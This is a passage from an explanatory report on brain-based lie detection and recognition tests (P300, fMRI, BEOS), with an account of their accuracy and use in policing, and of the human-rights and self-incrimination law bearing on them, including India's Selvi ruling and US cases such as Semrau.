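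The effect of stress is less certain. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* reports that money made no difference to the response, but a cash reward is a poor substitute for the threat of a life sentence. In the parolee study, blinking and movement spoiled far more of the recordings from the four men with wrong or indeterminate results than from the others. A frightened suspect might well blink and move as much, in which case stress would most likely make the test unusable. Deliberate countermeasures can also lower the accuracy of these tests.

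### A hypothetical example with 10 and 100 suspects

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if police use it on many people. A hypothetical test might give a positive result for 90% of culprits (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 90% of innocent people (its specificity). In this example, one person committed the crime, and nobody else knows the details.

If police test 10 suspects, they can expect 0.9 true positives from the one culprit and 0.9 false positives from the nine innocent people (9 × 0.1). A positive result is therefore right half the time:

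0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9) = 50%

With 100 suspects there is still only one culprit, but the 99 innocent people produce 9.9 false positives:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.9) ≈ 8%

So about 11 people would test positive, and at least ten of them would be innocent. The machine is equally accurate in both cases, and the only difference is that police have tested more people.

The numbers are plausible, since the New Zealand software wrongly flagged one of ten parolees who lacked the information. Defenders can fairly reply that police don't pick suspects at random. If other evidence already makes it 50% likely that a man is guilty, a positive result from the same test raises that to 90%, provided the test's errors are unrelated to the other evidence. Often they are related, because a man may be a suspect for being near the scene or knowing the victim, and either could also lead an innocent man to recognise the details.

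### Lie detection with fMRI

fMRI lie detection is supposed to detect the act of lying itself. To tell a lie, a person usually has to hold back the true answer and invent another, which takes some mental effort. Researchers ask volunteers in a scanner to lie in response to some questions and tell the truth in response to others, and look for areas where blood oxygen differs between the two. They can then train software on the difference and apply it to a new scan.

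Andrew (2025) notes in *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, that several companies have developed commercial versions of these tests. The companies mainly argue that a scanner measures the brain activity behind the lie, while the polygraph measures side effects such as sweating. However, nobody has found a pattern of brain activity that occurs only in lying. An honest witness also makes a mental effort when trying to recall a date or when embarrassed by the answer, and a liar who has rehearsed his story for months may need very little effort.

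The volunteers in such experiments also lie because the researcher told them to, which is closer to following instructions than to deceiving anyone. And a difference between averages may be useless for judging one person. Men are taller than women on average, but a person's height is not a reliable guide to their sex. Andrew raises the same problem with brain imaging in court, noting that samples are often small and findings about groups are hard to apply to an individual. He says that many of these technologies lack sufficient validation for forensic use. This is a serious objection to fMRI lie detection, because a court would need to know how often the method wrongly identifies an honest person as a liar under real interrogation.

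Researchers can also use fMRI instead of the P300 for a concealed information test. The test would still measure recognition and have the same problem of innocent knowledge, but it would need a much more expensive machine.

### BEOS

Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS) is supposed to show that a person took part in an event. The Indian neuropsychologist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed it, according to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. The suspect wears EEG electrodes and listens to short statements about the crime but does not have to answer.

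In the most famous case, from 2008, police suspected a 24-year-old woman of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic. Reason's *Brain Scans Used to Convict Woman of Murder in India*, which draws on a newspaper account, says that investigators placed 32 electrodes on her head and read out their version of events in the first person, with statements such as "I bought arsenic". They mixed in neutral statements, such as that the sky is blue. The software looked for signs that she had lived through the events rather than merely heard of them. The examiners concluded that she had, and the court convicted her of murder. According to the Carnegie Council, she was released on bail a year later because the evidence against her was insufficient, and that decision did not mention the brain test.

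If BEOS could do this, it would solve the biggest problem with the concealed information test, since a suspect who had only read about a crime would pass. But Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that there was no evidence for the claim beyond the word of the people making it. To test the claim, researchers would need two groups who knew the same facts in the same detail, with only one group having been present at the event. They would also need examiners who didn't know which group each person belonged to.

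The test may well implicate innocent people. By the time she takes it, a murder suspect has probably heard the accusation many times and pictured the scene, so the statements may call up vivid images even if she was not there. Some of the statements may also describe innocent events. An ex-partner may have met the victim at a restaurant, as police alleged in the 2008 case, without poisoning him. And a bystander who watched a stabbing has experienced it, just as the attacker has.

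Supporters of BEOS have tried to address the last point in *Differentiating Perpetrator from Witness Using BEOS Profiling* (Yadav, Dahiya and Mukundan, 2013), which they presented to American forensic scientists. However, Mukundan developed BEOS, and Dahiya worked for the forensic directorate in Gujarat, where police use it, so independent researchers still need to repeat the work.

### What happened to India's review of BEOS

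India's government sought an outside opinion on BEOS. On 26 May 2007 its Directorate of Forensic Science set up a review committee under the head of the country's leading mental health institute, according to *Committee on Brain Mapping* (2011), a ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The committee concluded in 2008 that there was a "sub-optimal scientific basis" for using such tests as evidence in court, the website Finding Dulcinea reported, drawing on coverage by The Hindu. The committee also found too many unaddressed sources of possible error.

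The directorate dissolved the committee on 13 May 2008. The government gave the reasons two years later in the Lok Sabha's *Brain Mapping* (2010). It said the committee had taken almost a year to do a three-month job, the full committee had not visited the laboratories in Mumbai and Gujarat, and it had offered no concrete guidelines for further evaluation. The directorate also objected to the interim report for "many scientific reasons", which *Brain Mapping* does not list.

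Some of these complaints are reasonable, and reviewers should normally see the equipment in use. But the complaints don't answer the committee's criticism, and neither do the "encouraging findings" that the government cited from the Gujarat laboratory's own study of the technique. Representatives of the Mumbai and Gujarat laboratories, which ran the tests, also took part in the meeting that decided to end the review.

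The official record is also somewhat unclear. In December 2009, the same minister said that the committee "has submitted its report" (Lok Sabha, *Brain Mapping*, 2009). He may have meant the interim report, since he said in 2010 that the directorate had dissolved the committee before it submitted a final one.

Police kept using BEOS. The Lok Sabha answer of 2011 gives the number of people whom three state laboratories had tested since the start of 2008:

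| State | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | Early 2011 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra | 132 | 90 | 46 | 1 | 269 |
| Gujarat | 27 | 44 | 32 | 1 | 104 |
| Karnataka | 68 | 2 | – | – | 70 |
| All three | 227 | 136 | 78 | 2 | 443 |

The decline began before the Supreme Court ruled against compulsory tests in May 2010. Karnataka stopped in February 2009 because it had no expert available.

*Brain Signature Profiling Using B.E.O.S* (2019), published by Axxonet, the company behind the system, gives later figures. It reports that the Gujarat and Mumbai laboratories had screened 605 people in 412 cases by court order up to 2018. This total probably overlaps with the government's, but both are consistent with The New York Times's report that police have used BEOS in hundreds of cases. The newspaper also reports that the method still has no international scientific validation.

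Karnataka has since resumed testing. South First's *Karnataka cops finally solve 18-month-old gold theft case* (2023) reports that in late 2022 the state's police headquarters told all stations that BEOS was available at the forensic laboratory in Bengaluru. Police then solved a gold theft after a year and a half without progress, and the case became a success story for the new equipment.

### Reports of police use elsewhere

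People who claim that police around the world use brain tests often confuse interest, research and routine use. Japan is the strongest example of routine use, but police there mainly use the older version of the concealed information test, which measures bodily responses such as sweating. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that Japanese police use the test widely, although it does not carry much weight in court, and discusses brain measures as a possible addition.

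New Zealand's police and corrections services took part in a year-long trial with Farwell and the Canterbury team, according to the trade magazine Police Professional. The trial was research on volunteers. Robin Palmer, the law professor who led the project, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the work had confirmed the team's initial expectations of the technology's accuracy and reliability. Two years later he co-authored the replication study by Afzali and colleagues, which concluded that Brain Fingerprinting was not yet a robust and accurate tool for detecting crime.

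BioEdge's *India uses controversial brain scan to convict murderer* repeats a 2008 newspaper report that Israel and Singapore were looking into BEOS, which does not mean that their police ever used it. Investigators in Nepal reportedly used both P300 tests and BEOS in a murder inquiry in 2024. Farwell has also tested people in American criminal cases, including James Grinder, who pleaded guilty to rape and murder after the test implicated him.

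### The case for the tests

Defenders of brain tests point out that the alternatives are bad, since witnesses misidentify people and suspects confess to crimes they did not commit. Andrew suggests that better ways to judge truthfulness might reduce wrongful convictions based on false confessions or perjury. BioEdge mentions the hope that BEOS could remove a supposed need for torture. But a brain test can also become part of the pressure on suspects. Indian investigators told a newspaper quoted by Reason that many suspects agree to BEOS because they expect it to spare them an aggressive interrogation.

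The best argument for these tests is that they could help clear innocent suspects. Some people in India ask for BEOS to try to clear their names, according to Inside BCI. In the hypothetical example of 10 suspects, a negative result is much more informative than a positive one, because a person who tests negative has only about a 1% chance of being the culprit (0.1 ÷ 8.2). Afzali and colleagues also think the P300 test could help confirm a claim of innocence. In their 2022 studies, it did not miss anyone who had the information, though there were only 11 of them.

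That is a reason to let a suspect request a well-validated recognition test. The suspect would still have to show that the culprit would have remembered the chosen details, because a guilty person who never noticed them would also pass. The argument does not support using BEOS, because nobody can tell how strongly a negative result suggests innocence without knowing how often the software misses a guilty person.

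Police also argue that a test can provide a lead without serving as evidence. If a suspect's response leads them to a buried bag of stolen gold, the gold is good evidence however they found it. This is fair, but newspapers report the cases in which the lead worked. Judging the method would also require counting the cases in which detectives pursued the wrong person or stopped looking because of a test.

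Supporters expect accuracy to improve greatly. Andrew thinks that combining brain imaging with AI may make diagnosis more accurate, and Afzali and colleagues expect further research to produce a powerful investigative tool. Better software will probably reduce errors from noisy recordings. But if only one of 100 suspects were guilty, a positive result from a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would still be right only half the time. For positive results to be right nine times in ten, a test with 90% sensitivity could flag no more than about one innocent person in 1,000.

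To show that a test was this good, researchers would have to test about 3,000 people without the relevant knowledge, under conditions like those of a police investigation, and get no false positives. The New Zealand studies had 44 such people, all volunteers. Even the larger study would show only that the test rarely marks an unfamiliar detail as familiar. Investigators would still have to find out how a suspect came to know a detail.

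## Freedom of thought and mental privacy

Human rights law might forbid police to force a brain test on anyone, even if the test never made mistakes. Whether it does depends mainly on which right covers the test. Mental privacy, the protection against others obtaining or inferring the contents of one's mind without permission, falls partly under the right to privacy, partly under freedom of thought and partly under freedom of opinion.

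### Three rights and their limits

The Covenant protects the mind in three consecutive articles:

- *Article 17* protects privacy, but only against "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, so some intrusions are allowed.
- *Article 18* protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may restrict how people practise a religion or belief, for example to protect public safety, but it may not restrict what they think.
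- *Article 19* protects the right to hold opinions "without interference" as well as the right to express them. It allows restrictions only on expression.

Articles 18 and 19 both separate what happens inside the mind, which lawyers call the *forum internum*, from what people say or do as a result. The state may have to stop a speech that could start a riot, but a thought that stays in someone's head harms nobody else, so the state has nothing to weigh against the thinker's freedom. In *Freedom of thought*, Ahmed Shaheed (2021), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN to set out everything the right to freedom of thought covers. He notes that states may not interfere with this right even during a public emergency. Article 19 is not on the Covenant's list of rights that survive emergencies, but the Human Rights Committee, the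 expert body that monitors the treaty, concluded in 2011 that no emergency could make it necessary to suspend freedom of opinion.

Suppose police want to scan a man's brain to see whether he recognises photographs of places where a missing child might be. If only article 17 applies, they can ask a judge for an order. The judge would have to decide whether a law permits the scan, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the likely benefit justifies the intrusion. As Ligthart and Istace point out, the state has to demonstrate the need and may never impair the essence of the right. With a child's life at stake, some judges would probably allow the scan. But if it interferes with the man's freedom of thought under article 18, the judge has to refuse, however much good it might do.

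If the man is a suspect, the right not to incriminate himself may protect him anyway. That right wouldn't help a witness who has committed no crime, so the choice between privacy and freedom of thought matters most for such witnesses.

The law is less clear-cut than this example suggests. In its 1993 commentary on article 18, the Human Rights Committee said that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts, but it based this rule on both article 18 and article 17, which allows exceptions. Ligthart and Istace place mental privacy mainly under article 17. They write that article 18 covers "some aspects" of it, including protection from the use of force to reveal unexpressed thoughts, and that article 19 protects the freedom not to reveal one's opinions. *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, an audit from the Geneva Academy, treats freedom of thought, privacy and rights in the criminal justice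 system as separate areas of risk, but a single forced scan could fall under all of them.

### The argument for an absolute ban

The case for never allowing compelled brain decoding, even by court order, goes like this:

1. States may never interfere with freedom of thought.
2. Forcing people to reveal their thoughts, or punishing them for their thoughts, interferes with that freedom.
3. Compelled brain decoding does one or the other.
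4. So compelled brain decoding is never lawful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a court could sometimes order decoding has to reject one of them.

The Covenant clearly supports the premise that states may never interfere with freedom of thought. The American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty, is a partial exception. It combines thought and expression in a single right, and Shaheed observes that freedom of thought does not seem to be absolute under it.

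Courts have rarely had to say what freedom of thought means in practice. Shaheed found the right in more than 100 national constitutions, but the European Court of Human Rights had avoided the question, and the Human Rights Committee had always decided complaints under other rights, with one possible exception. That was the 2003 case of Kang Yong-joo, a South Korean prisoner. Officials had pressed him to renounce his supposed communist views in return for better treatment and a better chance of parole, and the Committee found a violation. The case is a useful precedent for prisons, although the officials were trying to change his beliefs rather than discover them.

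UN experts also support the premise about disclosure and punishment, but there is little case law on it. Shaheed examined four proposed parts of the right: freedom not to disclose one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from their "impermissible alteration", and an environment that enables people to think freely. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee accepts that people have a right not to reveal their thoughts and considers it unlawful in all circumstances to punish someone for unexpressed or inferred thoughts.

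Even an absolute right to freedom of thought can't forbid every influence, because parents, teachers and advertisers change people's thoughts all the time. Somebody has to decide which influences are "impermissible", and will probably consider much the same reasons as a judge in a privacy case. The Advisory Committee doesn't settle which influences are impermissible for neurotechnology. A court that dislikes the results of an absolute rule can also define "thought" so narrowly that the rule hardly ever applies.

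### Four hard cases

The premise that compelled decoding reveals or punishes thoughts is the easiest to attack, because it covers very different techniques. A scan might show only that a woman recognises a photograph of a murdered man. International law doesn't define a thought, and Shaheed found that scientists and philosophers don't agree on a definition either. The legal scholar Nita Farahany told him that a thought has rich content, unlike an emotion, an inclination or a preference. On her view, the moment of familiarity behind a P300 response might not be a thought, in which case a judge could order the test under article 17. Other experts count emotions as part of thinking, or describe memories as thoughts the brain has consolidated. If they are right, the woman's response may well be a thought, and then no judge could order the test.

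This uncertainty matters because police can test recognition better than other mental content. A rule that protected only rich, sentence-like thoughts would mostly forbid things police can't do yet, and would leave judges to decide whether to allow the P300 recognition test.

A conviction would not necessarily punish the woman for a thought, either. If a court uses her recognition as evidence that she was at the scene, it punishes her for the killing. It would be different if the state detained her because software inferred that she intended to kill someone. The Advisory Committee worries about this in counter-terrorism, where officials might act against people who have done nothing violent. The Committee's reference to *inferred* thoughts matters because a ban on forced disclosure might not cover a decoder that produces gibberish, which reveals nothing. A court that mistook the gibberish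 for an intention would still be punishing someone for a thought, even though she never had it.

Police with a warrant can read a suspect's diary, which may contain more intimate thoughts than any scanner could find, so article 18's absolute protection of thought can't cover all information about what people think. Some contributors to Shaheed's study argued that diaries, search histories and the contents of phones are part of a person's thinking, and some people with dementia do use their phones as a substitute for memory. But if article 18 covered these things, police could never read a written murder plan. Shaheed recognized that this would complicate the justice system, and noted that such items already have weaker protection under the right to privacy.

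The best argument for protecting a brain more strictly than a diary is that people can choose whether to keep a diary but not whether to remember. That argument doesn't settle how to treat a brain recording that a hospital made years ago, because the recording exists outside the patient's head, as a diary does, but the patient never chose to write down what it contains.

Facial expressions are a problem for the claim that inferring a thought interferes with it. Detectives watch suspects' faces and jurors watch witnesses' faces to guess what they are thinking, often badly. If every such inference violated article 18, ordinary trials would be illegal. Supporters of a ban might reply that people control their faces but not their brain signals, but people can't control blushing or sweating either. An examiner can use a sweat sensor or EEG in a concealed information test to answer the same question.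 It would be odd if article 18 let a judge order one and not the other.

It makes more sense for a ban to depend on compulsion and purpose than on which organ the device measures. A compulsory test puts a suspect through a procedure designed to obtain something he has kept to himself, whereas a detective watching him sees what he shows to everyone in the room. This rule would also cover a forced polygraph. India's Supreme Court treated forced polygraphs and forced brain-wave tests alike in 2010, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), although the court relied on the right against self-incrimination. The rule works less well for a camera in the interview room whose software analyses the suspect's facial movements, because he doesn't have to undergo any procedure that he could refuse.

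Finally, a scan might free an innocent person. If a man serving a life sentence asks for a brain test to help show that he didn't commit the murder, the argument for a ban doesn't apply, since nobody is forcing him. But a badly drafted rule could still stop him from using the results. Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, once proposed that organisations process neural data only for health purposes or for research that relieves suffering or improves health. Read literally, that would keep the man's results out of court. In *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies*, Brian Nougrères (2025) recalls this proposal but sets out a more flexible rule that lets people consent to any lawful and specific purpose.

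The case is harder if the test that could free the prisoner is a test of somebody else, such as a witness who refuses to say whom she saw. Under an absolute ban he stays in prison, while a judge who applied article 17 could order the scan. Supporters of the ban should admit this drawback. Every absolute right has one, and the state may not torture the witness to free him either. But an exception would also do harm, because police would ask for it in many cases where much less was at stake. At present the ban's drawback is small, because the witness could spoil the recording by blinking, and the result might be wrong even if she kept still. It would grow if the tests became much more accurate, so an absolute ban is easier to defend now than it may be in twenty years.

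### The neurorights debate

Some scholars think that existing rights leave too many of these questions open, and that the brain and mind need rights of their own. Two proposals from 2017 started the debate. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno suggested four rights:

- *Cognitive liberty* is the freedom to decide whether to use neurotechnology on oneself, and to refuse it.
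- *Mental privacy* protects information about the mind against unwanted access.
- *Mental integrity* protects people against harmful interference with their brain activity.
- *Psychological continuity* protects a person's sense of identity against changes they did not agree to.

In the same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* in the journal Nature. Their priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, enhancement of mental abilities, and bias. They wanted states to write neurorights into international agreements.

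Yuste now chairs the Neurorights Foundation, which has turned these priorities into five rights. *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) lists them as mental identity, free will, mental privacy, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from algorithmic bias. Fair access concerns questions such as whether only rich people will be able to improve their memories.

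Genser and colleagues reviewed seven UN human rights treaties and concluded that the treaties were "ill-equipped" to protect neurorights. Of the five neurorights, they judged free will the best protected and identity the worst. They also criticized the Human Rights Committee's commentary on article 18 for not defining "conscience", which they think leaves people exposed to devices that interfere with their sense of self.

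The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as requiring severe pain or suffering. Genser and colleagues argue that officials who force a brain implant on a prisoner to make him confess are committing torture. But a headset that extracts the confession painlessly might not meet the definition, and might not even count as cruel or degrading treatment. They fear that this would give police a reason to prefer headsets.

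The example shows a gap in the law on torture that other rights can fill. Extracting a confession with a headset would violate the right not to incriminate oneself and, almost certainly, freedom of thought. The Advisory Committee readily concluded that forcibly extracting information from detainees with neurotechnology is already illegal.

The complaint about undefined words is also overstated. Human rights treaties seldom define their main terms, so that judges can apply them to situations the drafters did not foresee. Genser and colleagues themselves found that broad provisions are easier to apply to neurotechnology than detailed ones.

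Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar, argued in 2024 against creating new rights. The Advisory Committee describes his view as a preference for interpreting existing rights broadly and adding standards that explain how to apply them. One reason for this approach is that new rights can weaken old ones. If states agreed on a new right to mental privacy with an exception for serious crime, police could argue that the new, more specific rule had replaced the absolute protection of article 18. The Advisory Committee insists that any new standards must strengthen existing protections.

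Supporters of neurorights can fairly reply that an old right is of little use to a suspect if courts never apply it. A named right gives lawmakers something definite to adopt, as Chile did when it amended its constitution to protect mental privacy and integrity. Some supporters of cognitive liberty also want people to have a right to alter their own minds by the means they choose, which the Advisory Committee says international law doesn't currently grant.

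But even if states recognised a new right to mental privacy, someone would still have to decide whether it covered a person's recognition of a face and whether a judge could ever override it.

In practice the two sides have moved closer. Genser and colleagues mainly asked the expert bodies that monitor the treaties to update their commentaries. They also suggested a non-binding UN declaration, and would consider a new treaty later if gaps remained. The Neurorights Foundation now describes its work at the UN as helping to clarify and interpret international law. The UN Human Rights Council has also stressed the importance of applying the existing framework. So both sides want the Human Rights Committee to explain what article 18 means for brain technology, but they disagree about whether that would be enough.

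### Where the UN's experts stand

Shaheed was the most cautious of the UN experts. He set out competing accounts of what a thought is without choosing between them, and encouraged the UN's human rights bodies to clarify the right to freedom of thought, including through a new commentary. His report is good evidence that the right is absolute, but weaker evidence that it covers any particular brain test.

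The Advisory Committee was much firmer three years later. It considers human rights law an "adequate and flexible" framework that needs clearer standards and better enforcement. It also suggests that states consider an international moratorium or ban on technologies that risk violating human rights, including in policing and criminal justice. When discussing criminal justice, it calls mental privacy a core attribute of freedom of thought. This strongly supports an absolute ban, because it gives mental privacy the protection of article 18.

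Elsewhere in the same study, however, the Advisory Committee discusses the privacy of the mind under article 17, where it accepts interference "in the interests of society". It adds that the link between mental privacy and freedom of thought still needs exploring. A government that wanted judges to be able to order brain scans and the opponents of such a power could therefore quote different passages of the study in their support.

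Brian Nougrères approaches the subject through data protection. She regards neural data as highly sensitive and proposes principles for a model law that countries could adapt. Nobody could collect or process the data without the person's free, informed and specific consent. The person could withdraw consent at any time, unless the data could no longer be linked to them. Prisoners would have extra protection. She is more receptive to neurorights than the Advisory Committee, since her model law would define them as a category of human rights.

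Her approach would spare judges from having to decide whether recognising a face is a thought, because the EEG recording is neural data either way. Her consent principle also contains no exception for police or courts, so a country that copied it word for word would rule out compulsory scans. But this protection would be an ordinary law, so a parliament could add an exception after a terrorist attack, which it can't do to article 18.

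She defines neural data as information obtained from the nervous system with neurotechnology, a definition that doesn't clearly cover what software infers from a recording. Ligthart and Istace's definition includes the results of later analysis, and the Advisory Committee also mentions inferences.

Guterres combines the two approaches. His ban on compulsory and coercive uses has no exception for court orders, consistent with the view that the mind is off limits to the state. His recommendation on neural data is close to Brian Nougrères's principles, and Global Issues quotes his report as describing such data as "uniquely sensitive". On compulsory use, he goes further than Ligthart and Istace, who require consent "in principle" and warn that using neurotechnology without it carries a serious risk of violating human rights. They rule out compulsory recognition tests and lie detection for suspects,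 but their wording could allow exceptions in other cases, whereas Guterres's ban would also protect unwilling witnesses.

The ban also avoids the problem of defining a thought, because it applies to any compulsory use of neurotechnology in the justice system. It would cover the woman's face-recognition test whether or not recognising a face is a thought. His rule on excluding evidence, however, depends partly on whether police violated freedom of thought. If police tested the woman against her will but without ill-treating her, they would have broken the ban, but the judge would still have to decide whether recognising a face is a thought before excluding the result.

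## Self-incrimination and brain evidence in court

Article 14 of the Covenant gives everyone facing a criminal charge the right "not to be compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt". Police in many countries may still take a suspect's blood or fingerprints by force, because courts regard these as physical evidence rather than testimony. Brain activity is harder to classify. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India treated brain-test results as testimony and held that police may not force anyone to take a brain-wave test.

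### Testimony and physical evidence

The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in Schmerber v. California in 1966. Armando Schmerber was in hospital after a car accident when a doctor, on a police officer's instructions, took a blood sample against his will. The sample showed that he had been drinking, and a court convicted him of drunk driving. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the right against self-incrimination stops the state from making a person communicate, and Schmerber had communicated nothing. By the same reasoning, police can make a suspect stand in a line-up or try on clothing, but they can't make him nod in answer to a question, since a nod conveys what he knows just as a spoken answer does.

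The European Court of Human Rights similarly held in Saunders v. United Kingdom in 1996 that the right against self-incrimination does not cover material with "an existence independent of the will of the suspect", such as breath, blood and urine samples, or documents that police seize under a warrant.

There are two main reasons to protect testimony more strictly than physical evidence. Pressure can make a person say something false, but it can't change their blood group. People should also be able to choose whether to speak. In a brain test, the second reason can apply without the first, because the person may be unable to fake the response or withhold it.

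### A silent suspect and a knife

Suppose police arrest a man for a stabbing and he refuses to answer questions. They put an EEG cap on him and show him pictures of six knives, one of which is the murder weapon. His brain responds most strongly to that one, though he still hasn't said anything.

Prosecutors could argue that the recording is physical evidence because the man only sat while electrodes measured a voltage, much as a laboratory measured the alcohol in Schmerber's blood. The lower courts in the Indian case accepted a version of this argument, reasoning that a person who doesn't have to answer isn't testifying. Prosecutors could add that the police already have the knife. Indian law lets police compel a suspect to give a handwriting sample to compare with a document they already have, and a recognition test might look like another such comparison.

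The defence would reply that the voltage matters only because it suggests that the man recognises the knife, which is what he declined to tell the detective. Having the knife doesn't give the police his memory of it. Justice William Brennan anticipated this problem in Schmerber, when he wrote that lie detector tests may actually be aimed at "eliciting responses which are essentially testimonial".

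The American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Kristin Mace offered a more precise test in 2004. They argued that the right protects the "substantive results of cognition", meaning the knowledge a person draws on when comparing a question with what they already know. In their view, it doesn't protect simple reactions such as fear or hunger. Recognising a knife involves comparing a picture with a memory, so the right would probably cover it.

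The European formula is less helpful because a judge could use it to support either answer. The man's brain response is independent of his will in that he can't easily suppress it. But it didn't exist until the police showed him the pictures, whereas the alcohol was in Schmerber's blood before anyone took a sample.

The argument for calling the recording testimony is stronger because it depends on what the prosecution wants to prove. It also explains why the same machine can produce both testimony and physical evidence. If a driver crashes and an EEG shows that he has epilepsy, the recording describes the condition of his brain, and a court can reasonably treat it like a blood test. Andrew expects that courts may have to decide which kind of evidence neural data is, and they would do better to decide for each use than for each device.

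Under this approach, the right against self-incrimination would probably do little to protect a brain recording that a hospital or company made before the police became interested, even if it revealed the same memory. Such a recording resembles a document, which police can usually seize with a warrant.

### Selvi v. State of Karnataka

The Indian judges were deciding a group of appeals about testing people without their consent. The appeals concerned three techniques:

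- *Narcoanalysis*, in which a doctor injects sodium pentothal, a drug that lowers inhibitions, and an examiner asks questions.
- *The polygraph*, which measures breathing, blood pressure and sweating.
- *The Brain Electrical Activation Profile*, or BEAP, a P300 test that looks for recognition of details from the crime.

The court's reasoning about BEAP applies equally to BEOS, a different test, because in both the suspect sits silently while an examiner infers what is in his memory.

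The government relied on a 1961 decision in which the court defined being a witness as conveying knowledge through spoken or written statements. The judges replied that their predecessors could not easily have imagined these techniques, and that a person can also convey knowledge by pointing or nodding. A brain test gives investigators knowledge from the person's mind that they could not otherwise have obtained. The government could also argue that the person performs no voluntary act, but the judges thought this made matters worse, because the test takes away the choice between speaking and staying silent.

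The government also argued that Parliament had authorised the tests. India's criminal procedure code lets police use reasonable force to have an arrested person medically examined. In 2005 Parliament added a list of examples, including blood, semen, sweat, hair samples and nail clippings, followed by the words "and such other tests". Everything on the list comes from the body, so the judges read the final words to cover only other tests of physical evidence.

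The court also relied on the constitutional right to personal liberty, because the right against self-incrimination alone would not protect some people, such as those whose test results led to police harassment rather than prosecution. It held that forced testing violates mental privacy and amounts to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It specifically forbade police to force victims to take the tests. This was a real possibility, because the government's polygraph manual recommended making people who reported sexual offences available for testing. The finding of degrading treatment is easier to accept for a forced injection than for an EEG cap, but the privacy argument applies to both.

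The judges were also concerned about fair trials. A lawyer can advise a client not to answer, but that advice is useless if the examiner can get the information anyway. The client may not know what the test revealed. Indian judges sit without a jury, so the same judge decides whether to exclude a result and whether the defendant is guilty, and may find an excluded result hard to forget.

The government's most emotive argument was that a test might help police find a hidden bomb. The court answered that judges have no power to create exceptions to these rights, and that the tests are poorly suited to emergencies because they take time to prepare and interpret. Supporters also suggested that brain tests would replace police beatings, but the judges saw no merit in replacing one form of improper conduct with another.

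### Voluntary tests and what police find through them

The court did allow voluntary tests. It ordered police to follow guidelines that India's National Human Rights Commission had written for polygraphs in 2000. Under those guidelines, the suspect must have a lawyer and give consent in front of a magistrate. An independent agency, such as a hospital, must carry out the test with a lawyer present.

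Even when a suspect consents to the test, the result is not admissible on its own. But if the suspect's responses lead police to a buried weapon, the prosecution can use the weapon, so police still have a good reason to seek consent.

The rule against admitting results from voluntary tests doesn't follow from the right against self-incrimination, because people can waive that right, as defendants do when they choose to testify. The court reasoned that people have no conscious control over their responses, but they have no conscious control over their DNA either, and courts accept DNA evidence. Unreliability is a better reason for the rule, and the judges did doubt the P300 test, which had not undergone rigorous independent study at the time.

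### Indian courts since 2010

Some lower courts have continued to order or approve tests that the ruling forbids. In a case reported in 2019, a High Court ordered lie detector, brain mapping and narcoanalysis tests while considering a bail application. The Supreme Court reprimanded it for turning a bail hearing into a "mini trial".

The Supreme Court of India had to intervene again in *Amlesh Kumar v. The State of Bihar* (2025). A woman had disappeared in August 2022, and her family suspected her husband. When he applied for bail, a police officer told the Patna High Court that she would subject all the accused, and witnesses if necessary, to narcoanalysis. The High Court accepted this plan. The Supreme Court overturned the order in June 2025 and rejected the state's argument that the police needed modern investigative techniques. *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in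 India* (Pachauri, 2025) treats the High Court's order as defying settled law. If judges make this mistake 13 years after the leading decision, suspects without good lawyers probably face forced tests that are never appealed.

The Supreme Court of India also ruled that neither a voluntary narcoanalysis report nor the information found through it can be the sole basis for a conviction. The court repeated that the reports themselves are not directly admissible.

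Second, an accused person may ask to take a test when presenting a defence but has no automatic right to one. The Rajasthan High Court held in 2022 that the right to present evidence included a right to narcoanalysis. The Supreme Court disagreed because the method is unreliable, and left judges to consider each request based on the person's consent and the available safeguards. The decision concerned narcoanalysis, but the court relied on principles it had also laid down for brain-wave tests. Inside BCI reported in October 2026 that testing with consent was still legal in India.

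### Lie detection and scientific reliability in American courts

American judges have mostly rejected brain tests because the science isn't good enough. They use one of two standards to decide. The older one comes from Frye v. United States (1923), in which a murder defendant wanted to use a lie test based on blood pressure. The court refused because scientists in the field did not generally accept the method. Some states still apply that standard.

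Federal courts and most states follow Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The judge considers whether researchers can test the method and have done so, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Daubert is more flexible than the Frye standard because a new method can pass before scientists generally accept it, but judges without scientific training have to evaluate the research.

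The leading decision on fMRI lie detection is United States v. Semrau. Prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided care in nursing homes, of overbilling public health insurance. He said he had not meant to defraud anyone and hired the company Cephos to scan his brain. He appeared truthful in the first scan but appeared to be lying in the second, which covered a different set of billing questions. The examiner blamed tiredness and repeated the second test, and Semrau then appeared truthful.

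The trial court excluded the results in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2012. Nobody knew how often the method was wrong outside laboratory experiments. Semrau, who was in his sixties, was older than the people in the studies. The examiner admitted he could not say whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau was being truthful overall. Semrau had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so he could have withheld a bad result.

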